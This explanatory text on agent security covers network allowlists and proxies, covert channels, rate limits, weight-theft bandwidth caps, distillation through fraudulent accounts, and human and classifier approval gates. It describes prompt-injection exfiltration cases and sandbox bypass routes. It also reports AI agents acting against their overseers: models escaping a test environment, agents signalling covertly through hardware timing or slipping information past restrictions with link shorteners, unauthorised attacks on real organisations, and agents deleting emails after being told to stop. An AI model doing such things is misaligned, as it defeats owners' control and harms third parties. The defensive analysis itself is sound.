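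Better models also lose less performance under strict limits. On a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL's separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. This pattern makes sense because CaMeL depends on the model writing a good plan in advance, though the pattern isn't perfectly regular and five models are not many. When Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL and CaMeLoT with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks failed under both systems because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. They expect stronger planners to do better.

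Permissions and training complement each other in that a better-trained model makes fewer mistakes and gets more done within the same limits. But permissions will still block some useful work however good the model becomes. If a policy requires a trusted recipient and Bob's address appears only in a chat that strangers can post in, even a model that plans perfectly can't send him a message until someone vouches for the address or changes the policy.

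## Network isolation

Network isolation determines whether an agent's request reaches a service, before credentials determine what the service will accept. It keeps the owner's data from leaving the network and protects third parties whom the agent might otherwise contact or attack.

### From an air gap to an allowlist

The strictest form is an air gap, where the machine has no physical connection to any outside network. An air gap doesn't rely on correct rules or bug-free software, because requests have no connection to travel over. But in Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says that air-gapping AI data centres would require research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would be worth it. An air gap would also stop most agents from working, because they query a model on the developer's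 servers.

Engineers can get close to an air gap with software. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a container with no outside network, so it can't connect directly to other computers. Its only way out is a local channel to a proxy, a program on the host that forwards or refuses its requests. The same setup works for a virtual machine. In a cloud data centre, a firewall can block all outgoing traffic except what goes to the proxy.

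The proxy then needs a list of permitted destinations. Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list, and the user has to approve each new domain the first time a command needs it, unless an administrator has set the sandbox to refuse new domains automatically. GitLab, a platform for storing and building code, always lets its agents reach four destinations, including the customer's own GitLab site, and customers can add more. GitLab warns that these rules are easy to get wrong, for example by misjudging whether a project's own list applies, and suggests testing what the sandbox blocks.

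AISI's *Incident Report* describes the other extreme, a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which agents had open access to the live internet. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The testers had provided the connection because a real attacker would have one. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter controls on internet access among the changes AISI made afterwards.

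### One request through the proxy

Suppose the tests in auth.ts fail because a package, a bundle of code that someone else wrote, is missing. The agent runs an installer, which tries to download the package from a public registry. In Anthropic's container without a network, the request would go like this:

1. The installer can't connect to the registry directly, so it sends its request to the proxy through the one channel out of the container.
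2. The proxy compares the requested hostname with the allowlist. If the registry isn't there, the proxy refuses and the installer reports an error.
3. If the registry is on the list, the proxy opens the connection. When a destination requires a login, the proxy can add the credential at this point, so the agent never has it.
4. The proxy logs the request and passes the reply back to the installer.

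Some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. In this container those connections fail, which is a nuisance but means that no program can skip the check.

Programs encrypt most web traffic, so an ordinary proxy has to rely on the hostname that a program supplies and can't check it against the contents of the request. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox could exploit this to reach hosts that aren't on the list of allowed hosts. A proxy that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again gives a stronger guarantee. However, the engineer then has to install a certificate in the agent's environment so that its programs accept the proxy in place of the real site, and the proxy becomes another piece of software that can read the secrets sent through it.

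Inspection also allows narrower rules. In the cloud version of Claude Code, a proxy handles all use of Git, which developers use to store and share versions of their code. Anthropic explains that the proxy checks the details of each operation, such as whether the agent is uploading only to the permitted branch of the project. The proxy attaches the real login token and sends the request to GitHub only after the operation passes these checks.

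Network rules also depend on file rules, because an agent that could rewrite system files might be able to give itself the network access that the proxy was supposed to control.

### The phished employee

Anthropic's phishing exercise is a good test of what network rules add. An employee received a friendly email with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt. The result shows that the failure was repeatable, but it doesn't estimate how often phishing works in general, because every run used the same prompt.

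Sending credentials to an unfamiliar server is suspicious whoever asks for it, so Anthropic may be slightly too pessimistic in saying that its trained safeguards had nothing abnormal to detect because the instruction came from the user. A later model might well stop and question the request. But developers sometimes have good reasons to copy credentials to a new machine. A model that always refused would get in their way, and one that sometimes agreed would need a way to tell a legitimate request from one the user had been tricked into making.

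An egress rule doesn't depend on that distinction. If the outside address isn't on the allowlist, the proxy refuses the connection and the credentials aren't sent.

The protection also depends on how the proxy handles destinations that aren't on the list. If it asks the user for approval, as Claude Code's sandbox does by default, the decision goes back to the employee who has just pasted in the attacker's prompt and might well approve the transfer. Automatic refusal would have blocked it whatever the employee thought.

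After the exercise, the staff shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat system, to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive string of text to the thread that would show them if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Theft through an approved domain

An allowlist is much less useful when the attacker can receive data at an address on the list. Claude Cowork launched in January 2026 with a fixed list of permitted domains. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the security company PromptArmor documented a way around the list within two days.

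The proxy's list of allowed destinations included Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't function without it. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions, which Claude followed, uploading the user's other files through the API to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because the API was on its list. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called the attack a creative workaround.

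PromptArmor first demonstrated the theft with Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, but the attack also worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest at the time. According to The Decoder, another researcher had already reported the underlying weakness in claude.ai, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but allegedly not fixed it.

Every part of the sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic's engineers concluded that they had mistaken their list of allowed addresses for a filter on destinations, when each entry was a "capability grant" that let the agent use every function available at that address. The entry meant to let Cowork query the model also let it upload files to anybody's account. An entry for a code-hosting site has the same problem, because an agent that can download a library there may also be able to publish the owner's files.

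Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that intercepts traffic to the API and forwards only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine. A request made with someone else's key now fails, even though it goes to a permitted address. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's program. Anderson's requirement that a program can't tamper with the mechanism that checks it is presumably harder to meet there than on the host, since an agent that took control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

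Anthropic says the model's own defences couldn't have helped in either this case or the phishing exercise. That seems too strong for the theft from Cowork, because hidden instructions in a file are ordinary prompt injection, and better training would have made the theft fail more often. Training would still have left the route open to any attack that got past the model. The repair closed the route, but only for one service. Any other permitted site where an attacker can open an account needs a similar check.

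### Lampson's confinement problem

A program can also leak data without using a recognisable connection. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer running a program written by someone else, such as one that calculates taxes. The customer has to give the program private data, so restricting which files it can read won't stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem.

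Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places where the service can leave data for its owner to collect, such as a file. Legitimate channels are messages the service is supposed to send, such as the bill. The amount on a bill can encode information. A strict format can reduce this to a few bits, but Lampson thought getting it to zero would need much more drastic measures. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a service can vary how busy the computer is, and another program on the same machine can detect the change.

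Such a signal may be very faint, but Lampson pointed out that the service can still get a message through reliably as long as its effect isn't zero. Information theory explains why. If the receiving program reads each one-bit signal correctly with probability *p*, the most information that each signal can carry, in bits, is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Suppose *p* is 0.51, barely better than guessing. Each signal then carries about 0.0003 bits, so the sender needs at least 3,500 signals for every bit. At 1,000 signals a second, a 512-bit encryption key would still get out in about half an hour.

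One difficulty in closing these channels is finding them. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Jonathan Millen remembers proving mathematically that an experimental secure kernel obeyed its security model. At a meeting soon after, the kernel's designer explained how one program could signal to another by using up the disk quota. The model's rules covered who could read and write which data, and the signal didn't break any of them.

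Closing a known channel can also hurt performance, because the system might have to slow a program down or generate pointless disk activity to hide the program's real behaviour. According to Purdue University's lecture slides, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers can close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seems to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Millen was sceptical of the rates people considered tolerable. US government guidance had treated 100 bits a second as high, yet a channel carrying only one bit a second would leak a 512-bit key in under nine minutes.

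For a developer running an agent on a laptop, covert channels probably aren't the main worry. The attacker would need a second program that can receive the signal, and uploading files to an approved website is far easier. Millen also considered these channels hard to exploit, because the hostile program has to find the valuable data, encode it and send it slowly without setting off an alarm.

That difficulty protects less against a capable agent, especially in a data centre where many agents share hardware. When OpenAI used its strongest models to test its defences in autumn 2026, some agents passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI responded by monitoring for such signals. Monitoring can catch a leak but does not remove the channel.

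### Why agents stay connected

Total isolation would solve much of this, but Lampson called it "quite impractical" for the programs of 1973, since even a call to the operating system can leak. Today's agents need far more outside access. A coding agent needs package servers because most software depends on other people's code. A research agent needs search, and an office agent needs the APIs of its owner's calendar and email services. Even reading a web page sends data out, because whoever runs the site receives the request.

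Developers can reduce the number of live connections by putting a safer intermediary between the AI and the internet. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that ordinary code in ChatGPT's sandbox couldn't reach the internet, but that package installers could fetch code through OpenAI's own selected registries. A stored copy of web pages goes further, because an agent can read it without connecting to a live site. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models this way, although running and monitoring the tests still requires some outside connections. A stored copy isn't enough for an agent that has to act on live sites, such as one that books hotel rooms.

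Each intermediary also creates an indirect route out. If a confined program calls another program, Lampson's rule requires the second to be either confined too or trusted by the customer not to leak. A package server with its own internet connection isn't confined, so the isolation of every agent that uses it depends on that server's security. GitLab similarly notes that an agent that takes over a service on its allowlist gains whatever connections that service has.

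In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the models exploited shared infrastructure. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, they got out through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally. An audit of the models' direct connections would not have revealed this route, because it ran through a service that the environment legitimately used.

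SANS Internet Storm Center also describes a route left open in ChatGPT's code sandbox. The sandbox blocked ordinary web requests, but researchers at the security company Check Point showed that a supporting network service could still carry data in both directions. OpenAI fixed this on 20 February 2026, less than four weeks after Willison had described general internet access from the sandbox as entirely blocked. There was no evidence that anyone had abused it. Testing that ordinary web requests are blocked doesn't establish that every other route is closed.

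### What a more capable model changes

A model on a machine with no outside connection is cut off, however capable it is. This protection depends on people removing the connection, and they sometimes leave an environment connected by mistake.

A network connection left open becomes riskier as models improve, because a more capable agent can find more uses for it. Suppose a company allows an agent to reach 12 websites, each with 20 functions. The agent then has 240 functions, which it could combine in 28,680 different pairs, though the administrator may think of the list as 12 decisions. A strong agent may notice combinations that a weak one might miss and that nobody considered when writing the list, such as storing data with one function and retrieving it elsewhere with another.

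UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic's agents used ordinary link-shortening services to get information past restrictions during evaluations. The agents did this without being attacked. Anthropic thought flaws in its training environments might have led the models to expect a reward for finding loopholes.

An unchanged allowlist that was adequate for last year's agent may therefore be too permissive for this year's. Owners can remove destinations the agent doesn't need and limit the rest to particular accounts and operations, as Anthropic did with its API. They don't have to predict what the agent will try, but someone has to know what each service can do, including functions its operator adds later.

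Owners can also cap how much data leaves through the connections that remain. A cap could stop an agent from sending out a whole customer database, but a 512-bit key is only 64 bytes, less than most agents send in a single legitimate request.

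## Rate limits and budgets

Rate limits and budgets, such as caps on outgoing data, restrict how many actions an agent can take or how much data, money or time it can use. They don't change which actions it may take.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket, an algorithm that network engineers use to stop one sender from swamping a shared connection. The software keeps a count of tokens, which are unrelated to the text tokens that a model reads. The count rises at a steady rate *r* until it reaches a maximum *b*, the size of the bucket. Each action uses one token, and an agent with no tokens left can't act until the count rises again.

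In a period of length *t*, the agent can start with at most *b* saved tokens and receive at most *rt* more. It can't spend tokens it doesn't have, so it can take at most

*b* + *rt*

actions. Wroclawski (1997), in *Controlled-Load Network*, an internet standard, applies the same bound to the amount of data a sender may transmit, and requires it to hold over every period of time.

Suppose *b* is 20 and *r* is one a minute. An agent with a full bucket can take 20 actions in the first few seconds, but then has to wait a minute for each new one. Over an hour it can take 20 + 60 = 80 actions. If it then does nothing for a week, it still has only 20 tokens.

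A simpler limiter would allow 80 actions in each clock hour, but an agent could then take 80 actions at 1:59 and another 80 at 2:00. The token bucket would allow at most 22 in those two minutes.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter from a networking textbook, lists three ways to handle a request that exceeds the limit: delay it, drop it, or mark it and let it through. For an agent, a delay suits a long but legitimate job, while a security team could use marks to find actions to look at. The textbook also describes using two buckets together, one to limit short bursts and the other the average rate over a longer period.

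A token bucket uses only arithmetic, so a more persuasive agent doesn't get a higher limit. But the software has to count the right thing. One shell command can start a program that sends 10,000 web requests. The harness would count that as one action, while a proxy on the network would count all 10,000 requests.

### Attempts, data, money and time

Anthropic caps the number of requests an API customer can make each minute, with separate caps on the text going into and out of the model, according to *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. A customer who exceeds a cap gets an error that identifies the limit and gives the time to wait. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the API uses a token bucket, and a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, so a short burst can exceed it.

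Limits on data volume can protect a model from theft by slowing the flow of data out of the computers that store it.

If an agent gets stuck and calls a paid service in a loop all night, a spending limit ensures that the owner loses no more than what was left in the budget. Anthropic has set a maximum monthly cost for each customer organisation alongside its limits on requests. A spending limit like this is a budget. Unlike a rate limit, it doesn't refill as the agent works. In the formula, *r* is zero, so the total stays at *b* until the next month begins or someone raises the limit.

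Limits on running time stop an agent from working indefinitely. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on its subscriptions, partly because some people were running Claude Code 24 hours a day. The Hans India's *Anthropic Sets Weekly Limits on Claude AI to Curb Misuse, Maintain Reliability* reports that the $20 plan allowed 40 to 80 hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model. These may not have been clock hours, because Anthropic hadn't explained whether it calculated them from time, text or computation. A developer who wants a strict time limit can set the operating system to shut down the agent's sandbox after 30 minutes, for example.

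Many of these limits exist at least partly to keep the service running. Anthropic gives both misuse and capacity as reasons for its API limits. A limit that keeps servers from overloading may be far too high to prevent harm, so an owner can't assume that an existing limit is adequate for safety.

### An attacker's chance of success

A cap on attempts limits an attacker's chance of success even when the attack remains possible. If each attempt succeeds with probability at most *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is at most *n* times *p*. This bound holds whether or not the attempts are independent, unlike the exact formula for repeated attempts on trained safeguards, which assumes independence.

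A random four-digit bank card PIN has 10,000 possible values, so with a limit of three tries, a thief has at most a 0.03% chance of guessing it. An extremely intelligent thief has the same chance, because a random PIN has no pattern to work out. Without the limit, even a very simple program could try every PIN.

Attacks on a model are harder to bound because *p* isn't fixed. Suppose for now that *p* is 0.1%, and that the attacker's account has the token bucket from the earlier example. In an hour, the attacker can make 80 attempts, which give at most an 8% chance of success. In a day, the attacker can make 1,460 attempts, so *n* times *p* is more than 100% and is no longer a useful bound. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 77%. The rate limit only slows the attack, whereas a total budget of 50 attempts would keep the chance of success at or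 below 5% for as long as *p* stayed at 0.1%.

However, an attacker can learn from failed attempts and make better ones, and a stronger model can help them do this. If *p* rises to 1%, the same budget allows up to a 50% chance of success. The cap on attempts still holds, but the protection it gives depends on how well the trained safeguard resists each attempt. Improving the safeguard or lowering the cap reduces the attacker's chance of success.

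The cap also has to limit the attacker's attempts. It doesn't help against an instruction planted on a public web page, because the victims' own agents fetch the page and each may read it only once.

### Copying a terabyte

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the classifiers and account checks that the developer put around it. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

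| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Amount copied in the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | All of it |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 108 gigabytes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 11 gigabytes |

If the security team needs a day to notice the theft and cut the connection, a limit of 100 megabits a second is too high to help, but a limit of 1 megabit a second leaves the thief with only about 1% of the file. A slower theft is also worth less, since developers release better models every few months and a thief who needs three months may end up with an outdated one.

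A thief could shorten the wait by compressing the weights. If a version a quarter of the size still worked well enough, copying it at 1 megabit a second would take 23 days instead of 93. The limit is also hard to lower because the computers that hold the weights have to send answers to customers. If those answers come to 100 megabits a second, a limit on total traffic can't be lower than that. The developer then has to separate the answers from other traffic or find another way to recognise stolen data among them.

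### The limits around Claude's weights

Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a set of protections meant to withstand sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the model's weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying the weights.

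Anthropic didn't announce a figure for the limit. It expected to lower the rate over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed, even after compromising much of the company's systems. The limits were among more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Because of the limits, Anthropic also had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect and respond to other problems.

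The ASL-3 protections are still in force, but the bandwidth limits may have changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 safety policy, reports that Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. That commitment covers security controls in general. Anthropic said in its full 2025 report on the standard that it might change individual measures as it learned more, so keeping the standard doesn't oblige it to keep any particular limit.

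Anthropic has continued to revise its protection of the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk assessment, finds that concerns about models' hacking ability led to changes throughout the assessment, including its appendix on weight security. A model that is better at hacking could help a thief get into the environment or find an exit that the bandwidth limit doesn't cover, but it couldn't send a terabyte through a 1-megabit connection any faster.

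### Many accounts

Rate limits are much weaker when an attacker can get more than one allowance. By the textbook's arithmetic, *N* senders who each obey a limit with rate *r* and bucket size *b* have a combined rate of *Nr* and a combined bucket size of *Nb*. Under the earlier limit of 80 actions an hour, 20,000 accounts could together take 1.6 million actions an hour.

Anthropic applies its API limits to each organisation as a whole, so a customer can't get a higher limit by creating more logins. But this doesn't stop an attacker who can pose as thousands of separate customers.

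Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, one. Developers often do it with their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude's answers this way. According to Anthropic, the three companies collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. MiniMax collected over 13 million of the exchanges.

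Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

A larger campaign followed within months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign made almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The average account therefore made fewer than 860 a day, or about one every 100 seconds. A limit of one request a minute would not have stopped an account working steadily at that pace.

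Anthropic found the February campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of similar prompts. Once a company has linked a group of accounts, it can ban them or treat them as one customer. Anthropic uses classifiers to help link accounts, so a rate limit may depend on a trained model even though the counting itself doesn't.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists usage caps, account bans and charges for blocked requests among these methods. The charges make repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic also restricted moving Claude's reasoning between accounts and added a two-stage classifier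 to block attempts to extract it. The reduction came from all these measures together, so it isn't evidence that usage caps would have worked alone.

Bandwidth limits around weights avoid the problem of fake accounts, because they apply to all data leaving an environment, whoever sends it. A developer can likewise give a team of agents one shared budget. If each agent had its own budget, an agent able to start others could multiply its allowance, much as the resellers did.

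### What each action can do

Suppose a company lets a customer service agent issue refunds of up to $50, with the token bucket that allows 80 actions an hour. The most it can lose in an hour is 80 × $50 = $4,000. In general, if no action can do more than *h* of damage, the total damage is at most

(*b* + *rt*) × *h*.

This calculation works for refunds because the company has capped the size of each one. A smarter agent might choose the refunds more cleverly, but it couldn't get the total above $4,000. The harm from a shell command or a message to a stranger has no similar maximum. A strong agent might need only three commands to find a flaw and take over a server, while a weak one might waste 80 on failed guesses.

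Models released close together can still differ greatly in ability. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests of hacking ability in its system card. A company that replaced Opus 5 with Mythos 5.1 and kept the same request limit would therefore make each allowed request potentially more dangerous.

Ordinary efficiency gains have a similar effect, because they allow more work within the same limits. When Anthropic updated its API for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it told developers they could process more requests within their existing rate limits, partly by reusing stored text between requests.

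A rate limit still bounds the number of actions as models improve, but not the harm each action can do. If a new model could do ten times as much damage with each action, the company would have to cut its limit from 80 actions an hour to eight to keep the same ceiling on harm, for example with a bucket of two and one new token every ten minutes. Nobody can measure *h* for something as open-ended as a shell command, so the new limit would be partly a guess. Where possible, a firmer solution is to cap what each action can do, as the company did with its refunds, and to review both numbers whenever it changes the model.

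## Human approval gates

A human approval gate needs someone's attention every time an agent reaches it, whereas a company can set a refund limit once and leave it alone.

### One request at the gate

Suppose Codex is fixing the tests in auth.ts and needs to download a missing package, but its sandbox has no network access.

1. Codex asks to run the installer outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists other actions that need approval, such as editing a file outside the permitted folders or visiting a new website. Anything the sandbox allows runs without a question.
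2. The harness holds the command and shows it to the user.
3. The user refuses, approves the command once, or approves that type of action for the rest of the session.
4. If the user approves, the harness runs the command. If the user refuses, nothing runs and the model receives a rejection message. Any alternative it proposes goes through the same check.

Some products prompt users with broader questions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin prompts its user to approve a plan before it starts and to review the finished changes.

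The harness has to enforce the approval gate, because an agent can ignore an instruction to wait for approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

The harness also has to run exactly what the user approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the user the actual tool, file and recipient instead of the agent's description of them, and checking again if any of these change after approval.

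### Code that ran before the question

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed. In each case, Claude Code processed material from the folder during startup, before asking the question. A developer who opened a stranger's project just to review it could have run the stranger's code.

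Even an attentive user couldn't have prevented this, because there was nothing yet to refuse. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's settings. Anderson's first requirement applies here too, since a check can't protect against code that runs without it.

### What a 93% approval rate leaves out

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Within weeks of launching Claude Code, the company's engineers noticed approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from being asked too often.

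A high approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands people miss, since most commands are harmless. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A careful user might refuse all 10, plus 60 harmless commands she didn't want. A careless user might refuse 70 harmless commands and approve all 10 dangerous ones. Both would approve 93% of the commands.

To tell these users apart, a researcher has to know which commands are dangerous, usually by planting some, and count how many of those each user refuses. The researcher also has to count refusals of harmless commands, because a user who refuses everything will block every dangerous command but get no work done.

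Other figures from Anthropic are better evidence of fatigue. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans leave more room for disagreement than commands, but the gap suggests that people will push back when a request seems worth their time. Users also start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission prompts switched off.

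*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, so no approval prompt appeared.

A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts without removing the protection, because the user approves a boundary once instead of every action inside it. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut these prompts by 84%. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, describes a prompt that people click without reading as "configuration debt" and advises them to fix the rule that produces it.

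Some tools turn repeated approvals into a lasting rule, which is risky if the user approved them only out of fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. They also want tools to distinguish a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach, so that an agent doesn't respond to "no" by trying a slight variation.

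Experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. This can work well for code they can restore, but interrupting the agent can't recall an email it has already sent.

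### How many dangers people catch

Anthropic paid for a controlled experiment on whether people refuse dangerous commands, which an approval rate alone can't show. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

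Attention also declined during the sessions. Testers refused about 17% of early dangerous commands, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This is consistent with habituation, in which people respond less to a signal after seeing it many times. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research showing that few people pay attention to or understand permission screens when installing apps, and that people tend to accept consent boxes that look familiar. The same research found that a warning's design strongly affects whether it works.

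The testers worked in a practice environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the drop from 17% to 5% is hard to explain by low stakes alone, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps reviewers. They asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but a planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into the report. The final request is to send a permitted file to a permitted person, so nothing in it looks wrong unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

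Each volunteer used one of four designs:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

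Adding information cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%, but decisions took more than twice as long. The rate was 24.2% when the same facts were organised around the consequence. This further difference is less certain, because after statistical adjustment the plausible effects ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Neither design worked well when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

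In Yan's experiment, people without a software background received plain descriptions of 18 actions by an assistant. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions.

Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw bad requests more often. Bad requests made up half of the total in one study and 7 of 18 in the other, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Dangerous commands are probably rare in real work too, so Anthropic's result is more worrying, even though the company had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

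People also tend to trust automated systems too much and check their output too little, a tendency called automation bias. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. Technical experts were sometimes easier to fool because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. The study measured whether people became suspicious on their own, not whether they would refuse a specific request, but an approver who trusts the agent has little reason to look closely at an approval prompt. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and take little effort to check.

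### Models as reviewers

Developers have responded by having models do much of the reviewing. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, came out on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic began making it the default on most of its subscription plans that August.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews most actions other than those that only read information or edit files inside the project. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it reviews the action again and reasons before deciding. When it blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness hands the decisions back to a person.

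The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, while the full system blocked 0.4%. Another test used 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what its user had authorised. The first stage missed 6.6% of them and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

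In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without expecting it to overwrite the project's shared history.

OpenAI's version, auto-review, leaves the sandbox and the approval rules unchanged but has an automated reviewer answer approval requests instead of a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven refused actions, which left three for a person. On artificial test cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions.

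Anthropic also ran auto mode on the commands that its 1,053 testers had seen:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. A tester acting as a second check would have stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. At that level of attention, a routine human check adds little to the classifier.

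Results from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

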